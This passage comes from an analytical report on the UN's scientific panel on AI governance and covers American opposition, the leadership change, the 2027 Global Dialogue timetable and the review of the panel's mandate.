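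The texts that governments negotiate will be a better guide to the Panel's influence than the announcements. A draft framework or compact that adopts the Panel's definition of loss of control, or cites its findings to justify a particular duty, would be evidence of it.

### What American opposition changes

The Panel still has access to American science despite American opposition. Two American professors are members, and anyone can read the research that American universities and companies publish. The Panel's September brief relied mainly on OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, which are all based in the United States.

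However, the Panel still depends on what companies choose to disclose. The American government is best placed to make them disclose more, but it does not want to do so for a UN body.

Opposition to the Panel matters more after the evidence has been gathered. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government can act quickly against one, as it did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. If the Panel convinced every government except the American one that a new model was dangerous, those governments could restrict its sale and use at home, and restrictions in a market as large as the EU's might lead the developer to change it. But they could not stop an American company from building the model or using it in the United States.

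The effect on other countries is less clear. They can work with both the UN and Washington. El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, and its vice-president told the meeting that the country had recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. But Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the summer's AI summits. If Washington and Beijing each build a group of partners, governments may come to see the Panel as belonging to one side, whatever its reports contain.

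### The 2027 timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York, with the Panel's first full annual report |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact and may decide on the Panel's future |
| 11 February 2029 | First members' terms end |

The Panel will lose its most important supporter when Guterres leaves at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish it, because it belongs to the General Assembly, but will oversee the office that runs its secretariat and recommend the next 40 members. The United States can veto candidates for Secretary-General, so the next one may be more careful about promoting a body that Washington opposes. A Secretary-General who says less about the Panel could reduce its publicity, but might also make it easier to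 tell the Panel's findings from the UN's own proposals.

The second Dialogue could produce more than the first, because its Co-Chairs must lead talks between governments on "common understandings". A text that governments have agreed on would be stronger evidence of the Panel's influence than a speech. The Assembly's president appointed the Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In June South Korea had asked the Panel to establish "precisely where the case for global governance" lies. A clear answer in the 2027 report would be useful to those talks, though the Panel would have to give it without making recommendations.

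Governments also need time to read the report before each Dialogue. South Korea asked to see the 2026 report early so that delegations could prepare, but delegations received it less than a week before the Geneva Dialogue. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggested using the ten months between the two Dialogues to deepen the discussion and prepare more structured contributions. That will be difficult if the Panel publishes its evidence only days before the second Dialogue.

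Amandeep Gill said in Geneva that in New York his office would take over from the ITU and UNESCO as coordinator of the Dialogue's secretariat. His office will then support both the scientists who assess the evidence and the meeting where governments respond to it. This should make it easier to get findings onto the agenda, but it will also give the United States a better reason to say that the UN does not keep science and governance apart.

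The review of the Compact begins a few months later. The United States cannot end the Panel alone, because the Assembly can decide by a majority, and only two states voted against appointing its members in February. States could renew the mandate, change it or take no decision. They will have few reports to go on and few laws or policies traceable to them, so they will probably judge the Panel on whether they trust its work.

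Losing influence may be a greater danger to the Panel than abolition. Oweke wrote in June that scientific bodies which fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy "lose authority and wither". The Panel could keep its mandate but lose its influence if donors stopped paying for its meetings and ministers stopped reading its reports.
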